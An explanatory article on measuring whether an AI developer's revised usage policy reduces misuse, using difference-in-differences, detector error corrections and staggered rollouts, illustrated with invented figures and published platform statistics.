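# Measuring whether a new AI usage policy changes misuse: staggered difference-in-differences and event studies on platform records

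## Why a fall in misuse after a policy change is not yet an effect

A usage policy is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what people may and may not do with its models. Developers revise these rules from time to time, and some also publish figures on the misuse they find. Whether a revision makes misuse rarer is a causal question, and social scientists have a standard design for such questions about rule changes, called difference-in-differences. The analyst takes the change in misuse in a group that came under the new rule and subtracts the change over the same weeks in a group that did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1840s and calls it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today.

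On an AI platform, the data would come from telemetry, the platform's records of activity such as conversations, flags and bans. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a study that applies the full design to its own policy and internal records. The evidence on how well the design would work there comes from closely related studies and from reasoning about cases like the following one.

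### A new policy and a new model in the same week

Anthropic published a new version of its Usage Policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. On 9 November, three days before the policy took effect, the company released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to all its users.

Anthropic's announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. For example, the new section on deceptive campaigns forbids networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which the old policy already forbade in rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Other changes are more substantive. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, anyone who connects Claude to hardware that can injure people must now ensure that an operator can stop the machine and that it goes into a safe state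 if the connection drops. Anthropic also now prohibits sustained and needless abuse of its models. A few rules became looser. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new wording and found that the policy no longer has a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and no longer lists automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use.

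The new rules took effect for almost everyone at once. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use the company's apps, developers who build on its models through the API (the programming interface), customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and end users of the resulting products. The only exception is for certain government customers, with whom Anthropic may agree on different restrictions by contract.

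Suppose the company's records for late November showed a clear drop in flagged use, with the misuse rate in the consumer app falling from 12.0 to 9.0 per 10,000 conversations (these numbers are invented). The misuse rate is the number of policy-violating conversations divided by all conversations in a group and week. The policy may not have caused the drop, because a good deal else happened in those weeks.

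The model launch is the most obvious rival explanation. Fable 5.2 came with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) it generates output up to 30% faster than its predecessor, at a lower price. The company had also recently expanded the programs through which security and life-science organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model for vetted users. Any of these changes could move the misuse rate even if no user had read the policy. A vetted researcher who switches to Mythos takes along conversations that a detector (the software or human review that marks misuse) might have flagged by mistake. A faster and cheaper model attracts more harmless work, which increases the denominator of the misuse rate. An app with 1,200 violating conversations among 1,000,000 has a rate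 of 12.0 per 10,000. With another 333,333 harmless conversations and the same 1,200 violating ones, the rate falls to 9.0, even though no misuser has changed their behaviour.

Misuse can also fall because an event such as an election has passed. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 14 October 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations in Anthropic's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and the company expected that share to rise as Election Day, 3 November, approached. After the vote the share presumably fell, and election-related misuse with it. Requests that violated the election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or 0.2 per 10,000, so even their complete disappearance would explain only a small part of a fall of 3.0 per 10,000 in the overall misuse rate, unless they had multiplied in the last weeks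 of the campaign. But if an analyst looks only at election misuse, the end of the election could produce a steep decline just as the policy started.

The definition of misuse also changed. Personalised vote targeting is no longer a violation in itself, so a conversation that counted as misuse on 11 November may not count on 13 November, even though the user asked for the same thing. The ban on abusing the models, by contrast, adds conversations to the count. An analyst with access to the records, rather than only the published totals, can apply one fixed definition to both periods. A new or retuned detector would change the count in much the same way.

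Finally, developers have reason to revise their rules after they see misuse. Anthropic writes that its 2026 revision draws on new patterns of misuse it had observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. If some of that misuse was near its peak when the company drafted the new text, it would have declined even without the revision.

### What "the policy" refers to

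An analyst who could rule out all of these rival explanations would still have to say what caused the fall in misuse. "The policy" can mean the text, the notice users receive, the enforcement behind the text, or the requests the model itself refuses. These can change separately, as they did in Anthropic's case.

Where Anthropic only moved existing prohibitions into a new section, we have little reason to expect the rewording to deter a propaganda office that was already breaking the old rules. The text could more plausibly influence business customers. Cornelißen points out that a client, or a firm's own legal department, can now cite an explicit sentence when challenging a product team. Any effect of the text alone would probably show up among firms that want to comply but were unsure what was prohibited.

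A policy cannot influence people who have not heard of it, so the notice should be considered separately from the date the rules take effect. Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates the Usage Policy, and the trade press covered the revision within a day, with most headlines on the rule against abusing Claude. Notice therefore began around 8 October, five weeks before the rules took effect. The gap was a month in the previous round, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) appeared on 15 August 2025 for rules that started on 15 September. Users who change their behaviour during such a gap are responding to the notice while the old rules still apply.

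Rijo found a change in the enforcement wording that affects every customer. Under the old policy, Anthropic could throttle, suspend or terminate access if it learned of a violation. Now it only has to suspect one, and it can also respond with warnings or limits. The new wording sets a lower threshold for action, but outsiders cannot see whether staff now act on cases they would earlier have let go, and the company maintains that the revision mostly reflects what it already enforced. Some rules also have their own form of enforcement. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the main measure against abuse of the models is that Claude ends the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention bans for it.

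A model's refusals can change while the usage policy stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The Usage Policy of September 2025 remained in force, unchanged, throughout. An analyst who measured biology misuse by counting blocks would have seen a sharp fall in August, even though the policy was the same and users were quite possibly asking the same things. The 2026 text also states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

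So an estimate of "the effect of the policy" is an estimate of the combined effect of all the changes that reached the treated group but not the comparison group between the two periods. If new wording, an email and stricter enforcement all arrive together, an analyst can't tell from the records how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require a group that received one part without the others, such as customers who got the email while enforcement against them stayed the same.

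### The missing counterfactual

Measuring the bundle's effect requires knowing what the misuse rate in late November would have been without it. Nobody can observe this rate, called the counterfactual, because the same app cannot be both under the policy and free of it in the same week.

Some notation helps here. Write Y(1) for a group's misuse rate after the start date with the policy in place, and Y(0) for the rate of the same group in the same weeks without the policy. The effect on that group is Y(1) − Y(0). The quantity that difference-in-differences studies usually aim at is the average of this effect over the groups that actually came under the policy. It is called the average effect on the treated, or ATT:

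ATT = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over the treated groups

The platform's records supply Y(1). All the difficulty lies in Y(0), and research designs differ in the assumption with which they fill it in.

A before-and-after comparison uses the group's own past to estimate what misuse would have been without the policy. Misuse in the consumer app was 12.0 before the policy. If it would have stayed there without the policy, the effect is 9.0 − 12.0 = −3.0. Baker and colleagues call this assumption time invariance, meaning that nothing apart from the treatment changes the average outcome between the two periods. That is hard to believe here, because a national election took place nine days before the policy's start date and a model launched three days before it.

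### Two groups and two periods

A second group makes a better guess possible, but the example has to depart from the real case to include one. Suppose that cloud resellers did not come under the new policy until some months later, and that misuse among their customers fell from 10.0 to 8.0 per 10,000 conversations over the same weeks.

| Misuse per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
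|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, under the policy | 12.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| Cloud resellers, not yet under it | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −1.0 |

With T for the treated group and C for the comparison group, the calculation is:

DiD = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before)
= (9.0 − 12.0) − (8.0 − 10.0) = −1.0

Misuse also fell among customers the policy did not yet cover, by two thirds as much as among those it did. The remaining reduction is 1.0 from a level of 10.0, or a tenth, whereas the before-and-after comparison suggested a quarter.

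Comparing the two groups only after the start date gives 9.0 − 8.0 = +1.0, as if the policy had raised misuse. This comparison would be valid if both groups would have had the same rate without the policy, but they already differed by 2.0 before it began. The same four rates can therefore give an estimate of −3.0, +1.0 or −1.0, and the choice among these depends entirely on which assumption about Y(0) is most credible.

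Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels and misuse to drift over time. It requires parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, misuse would have changed by the same amount in the treated and comparison groups. In the example, misuse fell by 2.0 at the resellers, so under this assumption the app's counterfactual is 12.0 − 2.0 = 10.0, and the effect is 9.0 − 10.0 = −1.0.

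No data can confirm this directly, since the claim concerns a November that did not take place. The cost of being wrong is easy to work out, however:

DiD = ATT + (change in the treated group without the policy − change in the comparison group)

Any difference between the two trends is added in full to the estimate. Suppose Fable 5.2 reached the app at once but the resellers only weeks later, and the launch alone would have lowered the app's misuse rate by 3.0. Then the policy had no effect, and the launch accounts for the whole −1.0. If the app's rate would have fallen by only 1.0 without the policy, the true effect is −2.0, twice the estimate. A launch that lowers both rates by the same amount doesn't bias the estimate, because the subtraction cancels the shared fall.

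"The same amount" can also mean the same absolute fall or the same percentage fall. The resellers' rate fell by 2.0, or 20%. If the app's rate would also have fallen by 20% without the policy, its counterfactual is 9.6 and the effect is −0.6. Parallel trends is usually stated in absolute terms, but an analyst should be able to justify that choice for groups as different as a consumer app and a reseller channel.

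Using the "before" figures also requires assuming that the policy did not affect the outcome before it started, which Baker and colleagues call no anticipation. Users had five weeks' notice, so this assumption could fail. Suppose the app's rate before 12 November would have been 13.0 without the announcement, which lowered it to 12.0. The counterfactual for late November is then 13.0 − 2.0 = 11.0, and the full effect of announcement and policy together is −2.0, but the calculation in the table gives only half of that. If behaviour responds to the announcement, the treatment begins on the announcement date, and the "before" period has to end then.

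Even a correct ATT describes only the treated groups. The −1.0 is the policy's effect in the consumer app, and it doesn't predict the effect on the resellers, whose business customers may read rules more carefully or may have had less to change. When there are several treated groups, researchers must also decide how to weight them in the average. Baker and colleagues give the example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. California made up 4.5% of the states that expanded the program in 2014 but had 27.7% of the adults in them. On an AI platform, a single app may carry most of the traffic, so weighting every group equally can give a very different average from weighting every conversation equally. Either average is valid, depending on whether the aim is to measure the effect for the typical group or the typical conversation.

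Anthropic's actual rollout had no later-starting group to fill the table's second row. As Cornelißen notes, the rules also bind customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and they took effect for everyone on 12 November. With figures like those in the example, the company would see the fall of 3.0 in its records but have no later-starting group from which to learn that 2.0 of it had other causes.

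## How a platform's records become a misuse rate

In practice, a company has to build its misuse rate from unlabeled conversations, although the consumer app example treated the rate as a number the company could look up. Software flags some conversations as possible misuse, staff or other software check some of those flags, and the company then acts against some accounts and publishes some of its totals. If any of these steps changes, the rate will change even if users behave exactly as before.

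### From a conversation to a published total

A misuse rate based on conversations can change when people do more work in each conversation. Anthropic notes in its announcement of the 2026 policy that Claude has taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. A fraudster who once used ten short chats to build a fake bank website may now give the whole job to an agent in one session. The platform then records one violating conversation instead of ten for the same website. Harmless users make the same switch, which reduces the total number of conversations, so the rate can rise or fall depending on whether misusers or harmless users switch faster.

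Detectors then search the conversations. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's main detectors are classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to recognise particular kinds of violation during a conversation. Anthropic also compares the hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and it takes reports from users. Its update on election safeguards also mentions a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. A new classifier prompt or a few more investigators will change what the company finds. A shift of traffic between products can also change it, because the hash comparison runs only on products that Anthropic operates itself.

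Even a good classifier works only from the text, which may not show whether a request is misuse. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) points out that a request for an email demanding an overdue payment could come from a phishing scammer or from someone dreading an awkward talk with a business partner. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations. The request for a plan is easy to recognise as misuse, but editing a status report can look like ordinary office work unless the detector also uses the rest of the account's activity.

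A misuse rate can count every attempt or only completed misuse, where the user got what they wanted. If users keep asking for the same things but the model refuses more often, the rate of completed misuse falls while the rate of attempts stays the same. An analyst who wants to know whether a policy changed users' behaviour should therefore count attempts. Completed misuse is closer to the harm, but it depends on the model's behaviour as well as the users'.

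Classifiers typically score conversations, and the platform flags those that score above a threshold it sets. Lowering the threshold immediately produces more flags. Reviewers with limited hours then confirm or dismiss the flags. If flags double while the review team stays the same size, the number of confirmed violations may hardly change, and a backlog will make it look as if there was less misuse in the latest weeks than there was.

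The company then decides how to respond. If staff start warning first-time offenders instead of banning them, the number of bans will fall even if misuse stays constant. The policy text is a poor guide to when this happens. Anthropic added warnings to the enforcement paragraph of its Usage Policy only in November 2026, but it had listed them among its enforcement actions since at least February 2025.

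Finally, the company decides what to publish. Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that the act applies to. The company's general enforcement figures cover July to December and aren't limited to those parts. The two counts can therefore differ even if both are correct.

### Counting conversations, accounts or bans

The choice between counting violating conversations and counting violating accounts can change the measured effect of a policy, even when detection is perfect. Suppose that in one week 200,000 accounts hold 1,000,000 conversations, and 300 of these accounts produce 1,200 violating conversations. The misuse rate is 12.0 per 10,000 conversations, or 15.0 per 10,000 accounts. Suppose a new policy then persuades 150 of the violating account holders, who each had one violating conversation a week, to make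 harmless requests instead. Violating conversations fall from 1,200 to 1,050, which lowers the conversation rate to 10.5, and violating accounts fall from 300 to 150, which lowers the account rate to 7.5.

| Invented figures for one week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating conversations per 10,000 conversations | 12.0 | 10.5 | −12.5% |
| Violating accounts per 10,000 accounts | 15.0 | 7.5 | −50% |

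Both results are correct. The policy halved the number of people who misuse the app but did not change the behavior of the heaviest users, who account for most of the misuse. Counting accounts suits a company that wants to know whether people understood the rules, while counting conversations is better for one worried about the volume of harmful output. An analyst has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be tempting to report the 50% drop.

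Bans are a worse numerator than either, because a ban is an action by the company. Stricter enforcement can increase bans while reducing misuse, in which case an analyst who used bans as the outcome would conclude that a successful policy had failed.

Many banned accounts may also have little to do with harmful requests. The platform abuse section of Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits automated account creation, stolen payment methods, unauthorised resale, access from unsupported regions and the use of Claude's outputs to train other models without permission. If a company closes 100,000 automatically created accounts before anyone has used them, it adds 100,000 bans but no violating conversations to its records. Those accounts also count in the denominator of a rate per registered account, but not in that of a rate per active account.

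### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

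| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The largest change in bans did not coincide with a new policy. According to the version history that Rijo lists, one text of the Usage Policy was in force from 26 June 2024 until 14 September 2025, and the next from then until November 2026. The new rules may have contributed to the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million bans, which coincided with the change of text. But bans also fell by 37% between the first two half-years, when the older text applied throughout. They rose almost eightfold between the last two, although the newer text had already applied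 for 108 of the 184 days in the earlier one, the second half of 2025. If bans can change this much while the rules stay the same, a similar change after new rules take effect is weak evidence that the rules caused it.

Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban widened in January 2026. In both 2025 updates, it described bans as a response to violations of the Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also named its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which lists the countries where it offers its products. The bans counted since then may include people who only logged in from an unsupported country. But the new wording first accompanied the figure of 1.45 million and stayed the same for the figure of 11.4 million, so the wider grounds cannot by themselves explain the increase between the two. Anthropic does not break the total down by ground. It may have banned people for region violations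 all along and only later mentioned it, or it may have begun a campaign against such accounts in 2026.

The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, at 3.6% and then 3.5%, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. This could be because a looser detector caught more innocent users, the appeals team became more generous, or different kinds of users chose to appeal. The 42,000 reversals amount to only 0.4% of all bans in the half-year, but most banned users did not appeal. If they had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. The true number is probably well below that, since someone running thousands of automated accounts has little reason to appeal, but the published figures do not narrow it down much.

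Anthropic's child-safety figures show more directly how detection affects the count. The company reported 421 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such material, in the second half of 2024, and 613 in the first half of 2025. At that time it described only hash matching, which finds images that someone has already identified. In the second half of 2025 it described classifiers as well, and the number rose to 5,005. For the first half of 2026 it gave 15,079, now counted in reports instead of pieces of content. The classifiers don't explain the whole increase, because hash matching accounted for 12,614 of the 2026 reports and the classifier for previously unknown images for only 2,018. More uploads, wider use of hash matching or larger databases of known images must also have contributed, unless the change of unit accounts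 for most of the rise.

We can't calculate a misuse rate from any of these totals, because Anthropic does not publish the number of accounts or conversations they came from. That number was growing. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* reports that the number of paying subscribers more than doubled in 2026, based on card transactions from about 28 million US consumers. If the total number of accounts had doubled between the two half-years, bans per account would have risen about fourfold instead of eightfold. But paying US subscribers may be a poor guide to free accounts abroad, and accounts registered in bulk don't show up in card data.

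OpenAI's threat reports instead describe selected operations, including who ran them, how they worked and what they achieved. The February 2026 report, for example, describes a romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men, run through a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, probably from Cambodia. OpenAI estimates that the scam was defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and cautions that the main evidence is what the scammers typed. Readers learn far more about misuse from such a case than from a ban total, but they don't learn how common misuse is. The number of cases depends on what investigators looked for and chose to publish, so a report with half as many cases as the last would not show that misuse had halved. Anthropic also publishes case studies, and warns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel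 activity it has found.

### How detector errors distort the rate

Even an analyst with full access to the records relies on a detector that misses some violations and flags some harmless conversations. The detector's sensitivity is the share of violating conversations it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

Take N conversations with a true misuse rate p. Then p × N of them are violations and (1 − p) × N are harmless. The detector flags a share s, the sensitivity, of the violations, and a share f, the false-positive rate, of the harmless conversations. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives the measured rate m:

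m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 10 violations per 10,000 conversations, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In 10,000 conversations, it finds 8 of the 10 violations and wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,990 harmless conversations. The measured rate is therefore 18.0 per 10,000, and more than half of the flags are mistakes, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless conversations. This happens whenever misuse is rare, because there are so many harmless conversations that could be wrongly flagged.

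| Per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 10.0 | 80% | 0.10% | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| After, same detector | 8.0 | 80% | 0.10% | 6.4 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| After, new detector | 8.0 | 95% | 0.12% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 |

Suppose true misuse then falls by a fifth, to 8 per 10,000. With the same detector, the measured rate falls by only 9%, to 16.4, because the false flags remain. If the company also improves its detector in the same period, so that it finds 95% of violations but its false-positive rate rises to 0.12%, the measured rate rises to 19.6, which is 9% above its original level even though true misuse has fallen by 20%.

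A comparison group removes part of this problem. If both groups have the same detector and it doesn't change, the false flags cancel in the subtraction, and the difference-in-differences estimate equals the true effect multiplied by (s − f). With the figures above, that factor is 0.8, so the estimate has the right sign but is about a fifth too small.

If the company upgrades the detector for everyone at once, comparing the two groups fully cancels the upgrade's effect only if both started at the same rate. In the earlier example, the rate was 12.0 for the consumer app and 10.0 for the cloud resellers. If these are the true rates and nobody's behaviour changes, the upgrade in the table adds 0.3 to the estimate, because the app has more misuse for the better detector to find. That error is modest compared with a policy effect of −1.0. If the upgrade reaches only the app, it adds 3.8, which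 is enough to hide the policy's effect.

The false-positive rate also depends on what people talk about, so it can change even when the detector doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting on Election Day, about ten times the share in the company's October sample. A classifier for election misuse that wrongly flagged one in a thousand election conversations, and made no mistakes on other topics, would produce 0.05 false flags per 10,000 conversations at the October share of 0.51% and 0.5 on Election Day. The Election Day figure is more than twice the rate of election violations that Anthropic had published in October, 0.2 per 10,000. False flags on harmless questions, such as where to vote, would therefore look like a surge in election misuse.

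The October figure also shows how precise a detector of rare misuse has to be. If the 0.002% applies to the whole sample of 250,000 conversations, it is about five conversations. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 250 false flags in that sample. So Anthropic's method must have had a false-positive rate of at most 0.002%, either because the classifier was very strict or because a person or another system checked its flags.

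### Holding the definition fixed

The company can also change what it is trying to detect, as Anthropic did in its 2026 policy with vote targeting and abuse of the models. An analyst can deal with this by sorting violations into three groups: conduct prohibited by both the old and new policies, only by the old one, and only by the new one. The invented figures below add up to the fall from 12.0 to 9.0 in the consumer app.

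| Violations per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited by both texts | 11.0 | 8.6 | −2.4 |
| Prohibited only by the old text | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Prohibited only by the new text | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Old text applied before, new text after | 12.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| Old text applied throughout | 12.0 | 9.8 | −2.2 |
| New text applied throughout | 11.8 | 9.0 | −2.8 |

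The company's own series would fall by 3.0, more than under any fixed definition. Part of that fall occurs because the count drops newly permitted conduct, even though that conduct became slightly more common. The best fixed definition depends on the question. Conduct that both texts prohibit gives the cleanest comparison over time, but a new rule is most likely to change the conduct it newly prohibits, which halved in this example. Reporting the three groups separately is better than combining them in one total.

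Series for single categories break in the same way when a company rearranges its rules, as Anthropic did when it moved some election rules into its new section on deceptive campaigns. If the company labels each violation by section, election misuse may appear to drop sharply in November 2026 because some of it is counted under the new section instead. The previous revision caused a different problem because it took effect on 15 September 2025, in the middle of a reporting period. The ban total for that half-year therefore combines 76 days under one definition with 108 under another.

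### Holding the detector fixed

The most direct remedy for a changing detector is to keep a sample of conversations from before and after the policy and rescore them all with one frozen version of the detector, with the same model, prompt and threshold. In the example, the new detector would give 21.5 for the weeks before the policy and 19.6 for the weeks after it. The apparent rise becomes a fall of 1.9, close to the true fall of 2.0. The newest detector is usually the best one to freeze because it misses the least misuse.

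Even a frozen detector's error rates can shift when users learn to phrase requests differently or when the mix of topics changes, as on Election Day. If the detector reads the model's answers, a new model can also change its error rates, since a politely worded refusal may look less suspicious than a clumsy one. The analyst can limit this last problem by scoring only what the user wrote.

If the old conversations are gone, the company can run the old and new detectors on the same live conversations for a few weeks before it switches the old one off. The gap between their measured rates shows how much of a jump in the series came from the upgrade.

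Labelling conversations by hand avoids relying on a classifier, but it requires a lot of reading when violations are rare. The company draws random samples from both periods, and reviewers apply one written definition to every conversation without knowing its date. If the true rate is 10 per 10,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about ten violations, which is too few to tell whether the rate has fallen to 8.

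Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately reduces the amount of reading needed. In the example, before the policy, reviewers would find that about 44% of flags are correct, so the 18.0 flags per 10,000 conversations contain 8.0 real violations. A few hundred flags are enough for a rough estimate of that share. The other two violations are among the 9,982 unflagged conversations, and finding them takes much more reading. Reviewers can concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold, as long as the analyst weights each sampled conversation correctly afterwards.

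Labelled samples also supply the error rates for a correction. Solving the equation for m above for the true rate gives:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the new detector, m is 19.6 per 10,000, or 0.196%, so p = (0.196% − 0.12%) / (95% − 0.12%) = 0.08%. This equals the true rate of 8 per 10,000.

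The correction depends on accurate error rates, and when misuse is rare it is especially sensitive to the false-positive rate. Suppose the analyst believes this rate is still 0.10%, as with the old detector, when it has risen to 0.12%. The formula then gives 10.1 per 10,000, and the whole fall in misuse disappears because of an error of 0.02 percentage points. Reviewers would need to read about 460,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.12% to within 0.01 points. A platform is therefore better off freezing the detector, which lets unknown errors cancel, than correcting two different detectors separately. The correction is still useful for converting the measured change into a change in real violations.

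### What the archive still holds

All of this requires old conversations, which companies promise users they will delete. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, a notice about changes made in 2024, gives the company's default retention period as 30 days. That is too short for a policy announced five weeks before it takes effect. Anthropic announced its new rules on 8 October 2026, and they took effect on 12 November. Under the default period, a conversation from 7 October would reach the limit on 6 November, so an analyst who began work on 12 November would find no conversations from before the announcement. The company has to draw and score its baseline sample, or get permission to keep it, before it announces the policy.

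Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Announces Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* reports that in autumn 2025 Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who allow it to train models on their chats, while retention for others stayed at 30 days. People who plan to break the rules may well refuse. A sample from this archive could therefore show whether misuse changed among consenting users, but it would be rash to generalize the result to everyone else. If a platform kept only flagged conversations, an analyst could use them to remove the old detector's false alarms but not to find the violations it missed.

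Companies can also keep aggregates instead of conversations. In 2024 Anthropic used Clio, its tool for studying usage in aggregate, to estimate how many conversations concerned the US election and how many of those broke its rules. The October 2026 analysis used a similar tool called Anthropic Insights. A difference-in-differences study needs weekly totals by group, and these expose far less about individual users than conversations do. But if a company stores only the number of flags for a week in September, it can't go back in December and rescore that week under a new definition.

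Privacy protection also removes detail where misuse is rarest. If a tool withholds every category with fewer than 20 conversations, a category with five election violations will never appear in its output. Differential privacy adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can infer whether one person is in the data. Noise of ten in either direction would barely affect a count of 50,000 but would make a count of five useless. Analysts can pool weeks or categories to get above such limits, but pooling weeks removes the detail that shows when a change began.

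### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers have much less data. In August 2024, Nicholas, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, found that AI companies let researchers test their products for weaknesses but offered no information on how people used them. Developers have since published some usage figures, including Anthropic's analysis of election conversations, but the companies choose the topic and period, and outsiders cannot recalculate the figures using a different definition.

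Nicholas proposes three routes to better access, and data donation is the least suited of them to measuring misuse. Researchers would learn a good deal about homework or medical questions from the chat histories users donated, but scammers are unlikely to volunteer theirs. Transparency reports avoid this problem because the company counts everyone. However, Nicholas warns that their methods can be opaque and that they can end up serving the company's interests. Anthropic's ban totals are an example of opaque methods, since a reader cannot tell which violations they include.

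Direct access to the records would allow a proper study without requiring outsiders to read private chats. Companies could run queries for researchers or let them work in a data clean room, a secured environment from which only approved results can leave. Nicholas lists metadata that a company could share with or without the conversations, including timestamps, the version of the AI system, violations of the usage policy and refusals. For a study of a policy change, the most useful table would have one row per rollout group per week. Each row would give the number of conversations and accounts, the number flagged under a fixed definition, the model and detector versions, and the results of hand-labelled samples. Companies may hesitate to release even this much, because it could reveal how people abuse their products or how large their business is.

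An outsider can't tell from published totals whether a detector changed on the same day as the policy, but someone inside the company can check. An insider can also choose the definition, the detector and the denominator after seeing which combination looks best. Readers would have more reason to trust the result if the company published those choices before the policy took effect and let an outside researcher run the final calculation.

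## Where differing start dates come from, and what to do without them

Difference-in-differences requires a group that is not yet under the policy. Such groups exist when a developer introduces its rules in stages, which economists call staggered adoption. The analyst then has to find out why some groups started later than others, because whatever determined a group's start date may also raise or lower its misuse.

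### Who might start later

A developer could introduce a policy country by country, perhaps because a law takes effect in one country first. But countries have their own elections, school holidays and waves of fraud, and a detector may work less well in some languages, so measured misuse rates can diverge for reasons unrelated to the policy.

If the policy starts in the consumer app first and in the API later, the comparison is between people typing and software sending requests. One large API customer that automates a task can shift the misuse rate for the whole product within a week. New models may also reach the two products at different times.

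Subscription tiers pose an extra problem because users can switch between them. A rule that covers only free accounts gives some misusers a reason to pay, and those who do move their misuse into the comparison group.

New business clients might accept the new rules when they sign, while existing clients stay under the old ones until they renew. The two groups are hard to compare because new clients are still building their products, so their traffic changes quickly, and because anyone who opens an account to abuse it is also a new client. It would be better to compare existing clients who renew early with those who renew late, since the renewal month mostly depends on when the client first signed.

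Finally, a rival developer that has not changed its policy could serve as the comparison group, but this is probably the weakest option. The two companies launch models at different times and define misuse differently, and people who leave the first platform because of its new rules may continue their misuse on the second. That would raise the comparison group's misuse rate and make the policy look more effective than it was.

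### Dates set by chance, logistics or alarm

Companies often choose start dates for logistical reasons, such as the time needed for translation or engineering work. These dates are useful if they are unrelated to trends in misuse. They may be related, however, if a company starts with its largest or fastest-growing market, where the mix of users is also changing fastest.

Start dates set in response to a surge in misuse are much worse, because misuse in the treated group then falls from a peak that the comparison group never had.

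The cleanest dates are random ones. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, work out what difference-in-differences estimates in that case. They fix in advance how many groups get each date and make every possible allocation equally likely. With N groups, of which N₁ get the first date, N₂ the second and so on, the number of allocations is:

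N! / (N₁! × N₂! × …)

If two of four regions start early and two start late, there are only 6 possible allocations, and an unlucky draw could easily put the two most troubled regions in the same half. With twelve groups of accounts spread evenly over three start dates, there are 34,650. A platform can create as many groups as it likes by dividing accounts at random.

When start dates are assigned at random, the analysis doesn't need to assume parallel trends. In any week, the difference in average misuse between groups with two different start dates is an unbiased estimate of the effect of having one date instead of the other. This means the estimate is correct on average over all possible allocations, though the estimate from any single allocation can still be wrong.

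What the standard regression estimates is less obvious. This regression has one constant for each group, one for each week, and an indicator for being under the policy. Athey and Imbens show that random dates alone make its coefficient a weighted combination of effects of changing the start date. Some of these effects are of little interest, such as the difference in a given week between two start dates that both still lie in the future. Further assumptions simplify the result:

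| Assumptions | What the coefficient estimates, on average |
|---|---|
| Random dates | A mix of effects of earlier, later and no adoption |
| + no anticipation | A weighted average of the effects of having started, compared with never starting |
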